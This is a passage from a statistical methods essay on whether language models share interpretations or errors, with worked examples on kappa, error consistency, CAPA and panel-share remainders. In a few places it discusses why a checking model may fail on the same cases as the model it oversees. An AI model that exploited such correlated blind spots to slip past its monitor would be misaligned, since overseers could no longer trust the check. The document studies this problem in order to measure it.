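Engineers met the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, which aims to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of their outputs. The calculation behind this method assumed that the programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate development does not guarantee independent failures.

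They imagined a population of programmers and defined, for each input *x*, the share θ(*x*) of them whose program would fail on it. Two programs drawn at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is therefore the mean of θ², and by the definition of variance

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Eckhardt and Lee proved that independently developed programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. They illustrate this with two coins that don't influence each other. Under one condition each coin comes up tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the condition is chosen at random and both coins are tossed, each shows tails half the time, but both show tails in 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26% of trials, rather than the 25% expected if the results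 were independent.

Contested cases behave like the two conditions. If *P* is the average panel share over a set of cases and *V* is the variance of the share from case to case, then for two people drawn from the panel

average human-pair agreement = *P*² + (1 − *P*)² + 2*V*

and kappa comes to *V* / [*P*(1 − *P*)]. With shares of 30% and 70%, *P* is 0.5 and *V* is 0.04, which gives 58% and 0.16 as before. Kappa between typical panel members therefore measures how much the cases differ from one another, and it would be 0 if every case had the same panel share.

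A small variance can matter a lot when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, every program is right on the same 99% or so of inputs, and on most of the rest a few percent of programs fail. Five programs that vote then fail about a hundred times less often than a single program. If their failures were independent, they would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often.

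Their theorem is about averages over pairs. Any particular pair of programs could fail on the same inputs or on entirely different ones. Some pairs of people on a panel will likewise agree far more often than the average pair, so investigators should look at where A and B fall among all the human pairs (435 for a panel of 30), not only at the average.

### What Knight and Leveson found

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption on real programs. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from one specification, and their instructors told them not to discuss it with each other. The researchers ran every version on a million randomly generated tests and compared its output with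 that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 tests with multiple failures. Knight and Leveson calculated that the observed number was about 100 standard deviations above the expected one, and rejected independence.

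Pairs differ widely, which the averages don't show. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from California, failed every time it did. If their failures had been independent, we would expect fewer than one shared failure. Version 8 shared only one failure with version 12, which was also from California and failed more than 400 times.

Some of the common faults were misunderstandings. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested the angle at the chosen point for only one of the two possible values, zero and 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem were harder than others and led different programmers to the same faults. They also allowed that the unusual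 faults may have been easier to find in testing, which would leave the common ones behind. They believed that none of the common faults came from an ambiguity in the specification.

The experiment showed that the programs did not fail independently, but it couldn't determine how much of the overlap in failures came from difficult inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) returned to this question in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using twelve language models to write solutions to 224 programming problems. Different models failed on the same tests far more often than independence would predict. Letting five programs vote raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

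Nogueira and colleagues' baseline treats all tests of a problem as equally difficult. If two programs each fail 10 of 100 tests, it predicts 10 × 10 / 100 = 1 shared failure. But if 80 of the tests are too easy for either program to fail, all the failures fall among the other 20, and the programs will share 5 on average even if their failures are otherwise unrelated. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that tests vary in difficulty and analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately, which removes some of the effect. For ambiguous rules, a panel of people allows a finer correction because it supplies a separate baseline for each case.

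### Getting the human baseline right

Human-pair agreement is easy to estimate badly. The formula *p*² + (1 − *p*)² is exact for the population, but in a small panel it counts each person as agreeing with themselves. If *k* of *n* people say "prohibited", the fraction of pairs of different people who agree is

[*k*(*k* − 1) + (*n* − *k*)(*n* − *k* − 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

For a panel of 10 split five to five, the corrected formula gives 40/90, or 44%, and the simple formula gives 50%. Over repeated panels, the corrected formula is right on average, while the simple formula is too high by an average of 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is up to 5 percentage points for 10 people and less than 2 for 30.

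Using the same verdicts to select the contested cases and to calculate the baseline causes a more serious error. A clear case enters the set only when unusually many panel members happened to dissent, so their verdicts make people look more divided than they are. In the worked example with a panel of 10, human pairs would appear to agree about 52% of the time on the 63 clear cases in the set, when they really agree 82% of the time. Over all 152 cases, their agreement would appear to be 50% instead of 63%. Two models with unrelated verdicts on the contested cases agree on 70% of this set, so they would appear to exceed the human baseline by 20 points when they really exceed it by 7.

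The remaining 7 points come from the clear cases, on which the models agree 98% of the time and people only 82%. These points reflect a real difference in how consistently models and people answer easy questions, so the only way to remove them is to sort the clear cases from the contested ones more accurately, whichever formula is used.

Investigators can avoid the selection error by having one group of people sort the cases and another supply the baseline. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used a version of this with only three people. They reproduced text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts in each. All three researchers and 13 language models applied the same written instructions. Two of the researchers determined whether each text was clear or ambiguous, and the third researcher's answers served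 as the baseline for the models. The researchers then rotated roles.

In the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed more, the models matched the third researcher on 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%. The models also disagreed more with each other on texts that divided the researchers, so they evidently did not treat those texts as easy. In the higher-agreement tasks, the chance that two randomly chosen models disagreed was 7.5% where the researchers were unanimous and 25% where they split. In the other tasks, it was 8.5% and 23.9%.

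Three people are too few to show whether the models agreed more than people would have. When two of them disagree, the third must side with exactly one, so the two always average 50% agreement with the third. A two-to-one split is also weak evidence that a text is contested. If 10% of readers would dissent, three people will still split on it 27% of the time. Besides the people who sort the cases, a study of correlated interpretation needs at least two others, and preferably many more, to measure agreement. For the furniture shop, ten new people could judge the 100 cases the first panel marked as contested. At the rate Dong and colleagues paid, this would cost $150 before fees.

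Nakamura and colleagues also found that the set of contested cases depends on how the instructions are worded. When they rewrote the vague instructions for one task, Krippendorff's alpha for the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. If the shop revises its rule, it can no longer use the old panel's verdicts to tell which cases are contested.

The people in the baseline have to be competent at the task. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human annotators and several models labelled 90 items using scientific abstracts. Kappa was between 0.20 and 0.71 for pairs of models, with two leading models from different companies reaching 0.60, and 0.17 for the people. One of the two annotators was not an expert and agreed poorly with everyone, including the professional team that provided the other human labels. The low human figure may reflect that person's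 difficulty with the task as much as any real dispute about the items, so the gap does not establish that the models shared something that the people did not.

Each person judges a case once, so agreement between models should also be measured on single answers. Taking the majority of several answers removes noise from the models' verdicts but not from the people's. Suppose two models each answer "prohibited" 70% of the time on a case where 70% of the panel does too. Their single answers agree 58% of the time, the same rate as two people's. Majority verdicts from five requests to each model would agree 73% of the time, and the extra 15 points would come from the voting.

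### Threshold, plot or regression

Anyone can check a fixed threshold, and investigators can set it before they see any model's verdicts. It also keeps the baseline fairly even across cases, since human-pair agreement only ranges from 50% to 58% when at least 30% of people are on the smaller side. Its weakness is near the cutoff, where a case with 29% dissent is excluded and one with 31% counts fully. Even a panel of 30 can't sort cases that close to the cutoff reliably.

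Researchers can avoid a sharp cutoff between contested and clear cases by reporting results at several levels of human agreement. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) does this for a model that judges chatbot conversations. Five people labelled each turn independently, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the data. The model's performance depended heavily on how many of the five had agreed, which a single average would have hidden.

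The natural plot for two models puts the panel share on the horizontal axis and agreement on the vertical axis. Human-pair agreement follows a U-shaped curve, from 100% when nobody says "prohibited" to 50% in the middle and back to 100% when everybody does. Two models that answer like panel members will lie along this curve. If they share a reading or a lean, their points will be well above the curve in the middle. A second plot, of each model's own rate of "prohibited" verdicts against the panel share, helps to distinguish a shared reading from a shared lean. If both models' rates are well above the panel's across the middle of the range, both models lean towards prohibition.

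A regression uses all the cases at once. The horizontal scale is easier to work with if it is Dong and colleagues' disagreement score, *d* = 4*p*(1 − *p*), because human-pair agreement is then a straight line, 1 − *d*/2. In the worked example, *d* is 0.36 for a clear case with 10% dissent and 1 for an evenly split one. Between these points, agreement changes as follows:

- **Two people:** from 82% to 50%
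- **Two models with unrelated verdicts on contested cases:** from 98% to 50%
- **Two models with a shared reading:** from 98% to 90%

The comparison should use the fitted agreement at the contested end, with its uncertainty. Averaging the excess across all cases would be misleading, since models with unrelated readings already agree 16 points more often than people do on the clear cases. Weighting each case by *d* doesn't solve this, because the 900 clear cases would have a total weight of 900 × 0.36 = 324, over three times that of the 100 contested ones.

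Regression does not solve the problem of a small panel either. Random variation in the panel share puts some clear cases in the middle of the scale, just as it puts some in the contested set, and this raises the fitted agreement there. A straight line or a standard logistic curve can also fit poorly if agreement between the models falls suddenly once people begin to disagree. A reasonable plan is to fix the threshold in advance, use it for the main result, and publish the plot so that readers can see whether the result depends on the threshold. Regression is more useful when the cases cover the whole range of panel shares, or when investigators want to adjust for how each case was written.

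### Examiners and models on the Thai bar examination

In one small but detailed study, models agreed where people disagreed. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 language models grade 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination. All the graders received the same question, official grading rules, model solution and candidate's answer. The researchers did not let the examiners compare standards beforehand, since that could have removed the differences under study.

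The grading rules combine the correctness of the final answer with the quality of the reasoning. A correct answer with "unusable" reasoning earns 0 or 1 out of 10, while one with "good" reasoning earns 7 or 8. The rules don't cover a correct answer that omits the decisive section of the statute. In three of the 15 answers, the candidate correctly concluded that a seller could demand payment from a company, but did not cite the section that protects a third party acting in good faith.

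Examiner A treated the omission as decisive and scored these answers 1, 1 and 2. Examiners B and C scored them between 6 and 8, because the candidates had covered the substance of the section without naming it. All three examiners agreed that the conclusions were correct. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.34 over the five answers to this question, which means the examiners disagreed more than chance would predict. It was 0.75 over the ten answers to the other two questions.

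The models mostly agreed with B and C. On the three disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models averaged at least 5, and three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, with an average of 2.3, but it gave one of the answers 5.5, so no model consistently applied A's strict reading. The 22 models came from many companies and included both large and small ones.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues looked most closely at three of the models, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro:

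| Answers | Alpha, three examiners | Alpha, three models |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Five answers to the disputed question | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| Ten answers to the other questions | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All except the three disputed answers | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The models agreed about as well as the examiners where the rules were clear, and much better where the rules gave no guidance. A shared reading like the one in the worked example would produce this pattern. The alphas over all 15 answers also differ widely, but they alone don't show that the gap comes from a single question. Some of the models' agreement came from having the official solution, since the three models' alpha fell to 0.47 without it. The examiners had the same solution and still disagreed.

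The three models also differed somewhat from the majority's reading. On the answer with the widest split, B and C gave 7 and 8, while the models gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5, which is in the range for "acceptable" reasoning. Other models took the same side for different reasons. GPT-5.4 Mini scored the answers between 7.5 and 8 because the final conclusions were correct, even where it described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete in its comments. A yes-or-no verdict would have hidden these differences, and two models can give the same verdict for reasons that would lead them to different verdicts on another case.

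The models' similarity is also easy to overstate. Alpha over all 15 answers was only 0.56 for the group of 22. For examiners B and C alone it was 0.76, within the range of 0.73 to 0.80 for pairs of the three main models. Examiner A's dissent lowered the human figure, as one person's dissent can in a panel of three.

The panel's size, only three examiners, limits the conclusion more than anything else. If a third of all Thai examiners would read the rules as A did, the chance that none of 26 models drawn from the same spread of opinion would do so is about 1 in 38,000. If only one examiner in twenty would, the chance is 26%, and the models' behaviour would be unremarkable. A panel of three is too small to distinguish these possibilities. The three disputed answers also depend on the same omitted section, so they are effectively one dispute observed three times. The 95% interval for the difference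 in alpha between the models and the examiners, from 0.03 to 0.76, accounts for the small number of answers but not the small number of examiners.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a grading model by its agreement with a human panel can exclude a reading that the rules permit. The panel's average lies closer to B and C than to A, so a model with A's reading would score worse and be rejected. If an acting model and its checker were both chosen this way, both would have the majority's reading, even if the original candidates had different ones.

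## Measures of shared error when the right answer is disputed

Two models can agree more often than people do without departing from the panel on the same cases. Most measures of shared error assume an answer key, so they suit the 900 clear cases of the worked example. On the 100 contested cases, some of these measures are uninformative and others change with the choice of key. A measure that uses the panel share instead of a right answer avoids both problems.

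### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image-recognition networks and people recognise objects in the same way. Accuracy could not settle this, because two systems can each be right 80% of the time and fail on different images. The researchers therefore computed Cohen's kappa on whether each answer was right or wrong, and called the result *error consistency*. If A is right on a fraction *a*_A of the cases and B on a fraction *a*_B, then

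observed = fraction of cases on which both are right or both are wrong

expected = *a*_A *a*_B + (1 − *a*_A)(1 − *a*_B)

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the previous section, A and B agreed on 882 of the 900 clear cases. Suppose each made 18 errors there, nine of them on the same cases. Each model is then right 98% of the time, so expected agreement is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608. Observed agreement is 0.98, and error consistency is 0.0192 / 0.0392 = 0.49. If each model had made ten errors, with one in common, they would still have disagreed on 18 cases and kappa on the verdicts would still be 0.96, but error consistency would be 0.09.

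Geirhos and colleagues call their measure error consistency because accurate systems agree on most items anyway, so their few errors are the most informative. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, error consistency averaged 0.33 between pairs of people and 0.07 between people and a standard network. Between that network and one modelled on the brain, it was 0.71. The researchers consider similar errors necessary but not sufficient for inferring a similar strategy.

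Error consistency can also hide which kind of mistake the models share. Suppose the nine shared errors are all violations that both models permit, and the remaining errors are all permitted actions that only one model prohibits. Error consistency is then 1 on the 450 clear violations and −0.02 on the 450 permitted actions, and the average is still 0.49. B would approve every clear violation that A wrongly permits. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) makes the general point that pooled agreement mixes the error correlations for the two kinds of item in proportions set by how many of each are included. Investigators need labelled cases to separate the two correlations, and the clear cases already have labels.

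### When there are several wrong answers

Suppose a test question has four options for what model A should do about the delivery: send the phone number, send only the address, ask the customer first, or cancel the order. Error consistency counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong, even if they choose different actions. If they were right on the same 60 of 100 questions and chose different wrong actions on each of the other 40, their error consistency would be 1.

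Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, to correct this. It also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. If *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) are the two models' probabilities for option *o*, then

observed = average over questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*) *p*₂(*o*)

expected = *m*₁*m*₂ + (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) × average of 1 / (*k* − 1)

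CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The sum is over the options of a question. *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and *k* is the number of options. The factor 1 / (*k* − 1) comes from assuming that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. When only verdicts are available, the chosen option gets probability 1 and the others get 0. For the two models with different wrong actions, observed agreement is 0.60 and expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 / 3 = 0.41, so CAPA is 0.32.

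Goel and colleagues illustrate the use of probabilities with two questions that have two options each. In terms of the shop's rule, suppose the right answer is "permitted" for the first question and "prohibited" for the second. Model 1 gives "permitted" a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and model 2 gives it 0.7 and 0.6.

- Observed agreement is (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.61.
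- The average probability of the right answer is (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55 for model 1 and (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55 for model 2.
- Expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505.
- CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.21.

Both models would answer "permitted" to both questions, so both are right on the first and wrong on the second, and their error consistency is 1. Goel and colleagues consider that an overestimate because it ignores the difference in confidence. However, the CAPA between model 1 and a copy of itself is only 0.49, because an unsure model's repeated answers do not always match. Investigators should therefore compare a pair's CAPA with each model's CAPA against itself, just as they report each model's self-agreement alongside the agreement between models.

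*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time, compared with about 60% for the average pair on one data set. On another set, where questions had between three and ten options, the chance rate was 12.7%.

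Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline treats all wrong answers alike, although some are more likely to be chosen than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) address this problem in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They ask each model every question five times, then compare two models by pairing each answer from one with each answer from the other. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, they calculate the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. Their chance level combines the two models' error rates with how often all the other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide, so a match counts for less when most models choose the same wrong answer.

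### What changes with only two verdicts

When "permitted" and "prohibited" are the only options, two models that are both wrong about a case must give the same verdict. Agreement when both are wrong is therefore 100% for every pair, and so is the level expected by chance, 1 / (2 − 1). This means the measure can't distinguish one pair of models from another. Tieman and Markou's version still works because its denominator includes cases on which only one model is wrong. If two models share nine errors and each makes nine others alone, it gives 9 / 27, or 33%, before the correction for chance.

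CAPA can no longer distinguish between different wrong answers, for the same reason. Goel and colleagues prove that it reduces to error consistency when there are two options and only the models' verdicts are available. If the models' probabilities are available, it remains a separate measure.

Error consistency then closely resembles Cohen's kappa. Two models that give the same verdict are both right or both wrong, and if their verdicts differ, exactly one is right. Observed agreement on correctness therefore equals observed agreement on the verdicts, whichever answer key is used. The two measures differ only in expected agreement, which is calculated from the models' accuracies for error consistency and from how often each model gives each verdict for Cohen's kappa.

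Reversing every label in the answer key changes an accuracy of 95% to 5% but leaves expected agreement and error consistency the same. If the key labels every case "prohibited", a model's accuracy is its prohibition rate, so error consistency is identical to Cohen's kappa.

Goel and colleagues' objection to Cohen's kappa doesn't apply to verdicts under a rule. They had good reason to prefer accuracies for multiple-choice tests, where the order of the options is arbitrary and a model's rate of choosing option A therefore has no particular meaning. But "prohibited" has the same meaning in every case, so a model's rate of choosing it reflects how strictly the model reads the rule.

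### What could serve as the right answer

To use error consistency on the contested cases, an investigator has to supply an answer key. The panel majority is the easiest source because the verdicts already exist. An "error" then means disagreement with the majority, so on a case that splits the panel 70/30, 30% of the panel is also counted as wrong.

The majority is also unstable on nearly even cases. If 55% of the population would say "prohibited", a panel of 30 has a 23% chance of producing a majority for "permitted" and a 12% chance of a tie. Such reversals can greatly change error consistency. For example, the pair with a shared reading agrees on 90 of the 100 contested cases. If the majority matches the models' common verdict on all 90 and sides with each model on five of the other ten, each model is 95% accurate. If the panel split 16 to 14 on the market research case, one of the 90,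 and two of the 16 changed their minds, the label would reverse and both models' accuracy would drop to 94%.

| Labels reversed among the 90 | Accuracy of each model | Expected agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 94% | 0.887 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.820 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 85% | 0.745 | 0.61 |
| 45 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.80 |

The models' verdicts do not change from row to row, so agreement stays at 90% and Cohen's kappa at 0.80. With no labels reversed, error consistency does not indicate a shared reading, because it counts agreement with the majority as competence that needs no further explanation. That is reasonable for a clear case, but when a case divides people almost evenly, two models that both side with the slightly larger group have still agreed more than two people would. Error consistency is much less sensitive to reversed labels when the models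 side with the majority only about half the time, because near 50% accuracy one reversed label changes expected agreement by just 0.0002.

A ruling by an authorised person, such as the shop's owner, gives a stable label with a clear meaning. It suits a shop that wants to know whether A and B share mistakes about what the owner intended. But the case is still contested after the ruling. Another owner might have ruled the other way on the phone number, and error consistency would change even though neither model's reading had changed. The owner should rule without seeing the models' verdicts, which might otherwise influence the ruling.

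Some statistical methods estimate a missing answer key from the judges' answers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) treats the right answer as an unobserved yes-or-no label and estimates how the judges' votes depend on one another for a given label. This may help with clear cases that nobody has had time to label. It is less suitable for contested cases because it assumes that each case has a single right answer.

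The panel share does not depend on such an assumption. If 16 of 30 people say "prohibited", the share is 0.53, and if two of them change their minds, it falls only to 0.47.

### Correlating the remainders

To use the share, score each verdict as 1 for "prohibited" and 0 for "permitted", and subtract the panel share *s*. What is left is the model's remainder on that case:

*r*_A = *v*_A − *s*

The value *v*_A can be A's verdict, the fraction of its repeated answers that say "prohibited", or its probability for "prohibited". B's remainder is *r*_B = *v*_B − *s*. The measure is the ordinary correlation between *r*_A and *r*_B across the contested cases. It is positive if A tends to be stricter than the panel on the cases where B is stricter, and more lenient where B is more lenient.

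Consider again two models that answer like randomly chosen panel members, with a panel share of 30% on half of the cases and 70% on the other half. Kappa was 0.16 for this pair. On a case with a share of 0.7, a model's remainder is 0.3 if it prohibits and −0.7 if it permits. The product of the two remainders is:

- 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if both prohibit, with probability 0.49
- 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.21 if they differ, with probability 0.42
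- (−0.7) × (−0.7) = 0.49 if both permit, with probability 0.09

The average product is 0.0441 − 0.0882 + 0.0441 = 0, and the same calculation gives 0 for a share of 0.3. Each model's average remainder is also 0, so the correlation is 0, which means that subtracting the share has removed exactly the agreement that came from the cases.

### Why the average remainder needs its own line

A correlation compares each remainder with the model's own average, so it misses anything that is constant across the cases. For example, two models that each prohibit 90% of the cases on which the panel is evenly split have an average remainder of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If their verdicts are otherwise unrelated, the correlation is 0 and their shared lean shows only in the averages. Geirhos and colleagues leave correlation out of their comparison of measures because earlier work had found it unsuitable for measuring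 agreement.

The remainders account exactly for the excess agreement defined in the previous section:

excess = 2 × covariance of *r*_A and *r*_B + 2 × (average *r*_A) × (average *r*_B) + average of (2*s* − 1)(*r*_A + *r*_B)

The covariance reflects departures that the models share from case to case, and the product of the averages reflects a shared lean. If one model leaned towards prohibition by 0.4 and the other towards permission by 0.4, the product would be negative and the models' agreement rate would be 32 percentage points lower than people's. The last term is positive when the models follow the panel's majority more consistently than individual people do.

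| Contested cases | Kappa | Correlation of remainders | Average remainder of each model | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated verdicts, panel evenly split | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared reading, panel evenly split | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 40 |
| Shared lean, panel evenly split | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 32 |
| Models answer like panel members, shares of 30% and 70% | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both models always follow the majority, shares of 30% and 70% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 42 |

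The last row shows a weakness of the correlation. Both models have a remainder of 0.3 whenever the share is 0.7 and −0.3 whenever it is 0.3, so the correlation is 1 even though both models always give the majority's answer. This counts as correlated interpretation by the definition used here, since the models agree on every case and people agree on 58%, but the reading is not peculiar to the models. A plot of each model's remainders against the panel share shows this pattern, because the remainders rise with the share. Taking the majority of several answers from each model can create the same pattern, which is another reason to use single answers for the main result.

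The correlation between the two models' remainders is undefined if both models' probabilities match the panel share on every case, because every remainder is then 0. If the probabilities are very close to the share, the correlation depends on tiny deviations, so investigators should also report the covariance, which would be near 0. Some models keep all their probabilities near the middle of the scale, which affects the average remainder.

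### Errors in the reference affect both models

Kim and colleagues used a form of this method on a task without clear right answers. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, rated 450 of the pairs by hand, and subtracted the human rating from each model's. They then correlated these differences between models, but noted that such ratings are subjective.

Subtracting one person's rating from both models' ratings can make the remainders correlate, because if that person is unusually harsh about a résumé, both remainders go up. Even if the two models and the person gave unrelated ratings with the same spread, the two remainders would have a correlation of 0.5.

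A small panel causes a milder version of the same problem. With a panel of *n* people, the estimated share differs from the population's by chance, and the investigator subtracts this same error from both models' verdicts. For two models that answer like random members of the population, the correlation is then

1 / (*n* + 1)

This is 0.5 for one person, 0.09 for ten and 0.03 for 30. Investigators can remove the effect by splitting the panel at random and subtracting one half's share from A's verdicts and the other half's from B's. This makes the errors in the two shares independent but the remainders somewhat noisier. As with human-pair agreement, the people who supply the shares should not be those whose verdicts were used to select the contested cases.

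### Why the reference should come from people

Investigators can also use the models' own answers to estimate what to subtract. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) did this with item response theory, which predicts the chance of a right answer from a model's ability and a question's difficulty. They subtracted the predicted chance from each model's result on each question, removed the average remainder and correlated what was left between models. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 72 models, allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations found with Goel's and Kim's baselines. Some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

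That result has two possible explanations. The models may have seemed alike only because some questions are hard for everyone. Or the models may have so much in common that the calculation attributed their shared errors to the difficulty of the questions. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, hardly any correlation remained, but the correlation grew as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any dependence between models.

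*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the choice of reference had a similarly large effect in tests of rough numerical estimation. The answers of two members of the same team had a correlation between −0.01 and 0.03 when measured against the mean for the item and run. The average errors of two different models, measured against the true value, had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme quantities.

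For contested cases, a baseline estimated from models could include the shared reading investigators are trying to detect and so hide it, as a panel of models could. A human panel avoids this problem, although Jo and colleagues rightly point out that it commits the investigator to a particular group of people.

### Scoring one model against the panel

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, also use a panel's answers on each item, but to compare one model with people. They showed 45 vision models the black silhouettes of 80 objects that ten people had already tried to identify. For each silhouette, *m* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *p* is the fraction of people who are right. Their score is

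observed = average of *mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*)

expected = *m̄p̄* + (1 − *m̄*)(1 − *p̄*)

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 2 × covariance of *m* and *p* / (1 − expected)

where *m̄* and *p̄* are the averages over all items. The score is high if the model fails on the items that people find hard. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.489, which serves as a human benchmark. Athreya and Malladi also scored each person against the average of the other nine, and the mean was almost the same, at 0.487.

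The formula works without an answer key if *m* becomes the model's verdict *v* and *p* becomes the panel share *s*. In the example with shares of 30% and 70%, a model that answers like a random panel member has a covariance of 0.04 with the share, so its score is 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16. This is the same 0.16 that kappa gives for two such models. The connection is

covariance of *v*_A and *v*_B = covariance of *v*_A and *s* + covariance of *v*_B and *s* − variance of *s* + covariance of *r*_A and *r*_B

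In this example, the right-hand side is 0.04 + 0.04 − 0.04 + 0 = 0.04. Athreya and Malladi's score depends on the covariance between one model and the panel, while the last term measures what the two models share beyond what each shares with the panel. Two models that each score 0.16 could have nothing else in common, or they could share a reading that the panel does not. The panel score can therefore usefully supplement the correlation of remainders but cannot replace it.

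### Matching the measure to the data

When there are more than two options, such as "permitted", "prohibited" and "ask first", researchers can calculate a remainder for each option by subtracting the share of the panel that chose it. Human-pair agreement is then the sum of the squared shares. The table applies when clear cases have an answer key and contested cases have only panel shares.

| Reference | Options | Models' answers | Suitable measure |
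|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Two | Verdicts only | Error consistency, calculated separately for violations and permitted actions |
| Answer key | Two | Probabilities | CAPA, compared with each model's CAPA with itself |
| Answer key | Several | One verdict per question | CAPA with probabilities of 0 and 1, or agreement when both models are wrong |
| Answer key | Several | Repeated verdicts from many models | Tieman and Markou's measure |
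| Answer key | Several | Probabilities | CAPA, compared with each model's CAPA with itself |
| Panel shares | Two | Verdicts only | Correlation of remainders, with each model's average remainder and the excess agreement |
| Panel shares | Two | Probabilities | The same, with the covariance of the remainders |
| Panel shares | Several | Verdicts or probabilities | Remainders for each option, with the excess agreement |
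| Neither | Two or several | Verdicts only | Cohen's kappa, which cannot separate a shared reading from the effect of the cases |

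## How many cases are needed, and whether related models agree more

A kappa of 0.80 on 100 contested cases is an estimate, and another 100 cases written the same way would give a somewhat different value. In the worked example, 100 cases are enough to show that models A and B agree more than people do. Showing that models from the same company agree more than models from different companies takes more than 100 cases, several rules and at least eight models.

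### The margin of error on 100 cases

Suppose each model prohibits half of the contested cases, so that expected agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then 2*p*ₒ − 1, and its uncertainty follows from that of observed agreement:

1. The standard error of observed agreement, which is its typical distance from the true value, is √(*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ) / *N*). For the pair with a shared reading, this is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03.
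2. Kappa changes twice as fast as observed agreement, so its standard error is 0.06.
3. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives a margin of 0.12.

The true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.92. In general, the standard error with balanced verdicts is √((1 − κ²) / *N*), which gives these margins:

| Contested cases | Kappa of 0 | Kappa of 0.50 | Kappa of 0.80 |
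|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.20 | ±0.17 | ±0.12 |
| 400 | ±0.10 | ±0.08 | ±0.06 |
| 1,000 | ±0.06 | ±0.05 | ±0.04 |

Unbalanced verdicts make the margin much wider. In the batch with a kappa of 0.44, both models permitted 85 cases, both prohibited 5, and each prohibited 5 that the other permitted. The usual large-sample formula gives a margin of 0.29 around that kappa. The models prohibited only 15 of the cases between them, so a few different verdicts could change the result.

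The excess over human-pair agreement is easier to establish in the worked example because it is so large. With an evenly split panel, the two models with a shared reading agree 40 percentage points more often than two people do. The margin of error is 6 points with 100 cases and 12 with 25, if human-pair agreement is known exactly. Smaller effects need more cases, since a sample of 100 would often miss a true excess below about 14 points.

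### Resampling the cases

The bootstrap is a way to find the margin without assuming balanced verdicts. Klein and colleagues recommend it for error consistency, and it also works for kappa, the excess and the correlation of remainders. It uses the sample as a stand-in for all the cases that someone could have written:

1. Make a table with one row per contested case, containing both models' verdicts and the panel's.
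2. Draw 100 rows at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some cases will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
3. Calculate the measure on the rows drawn.
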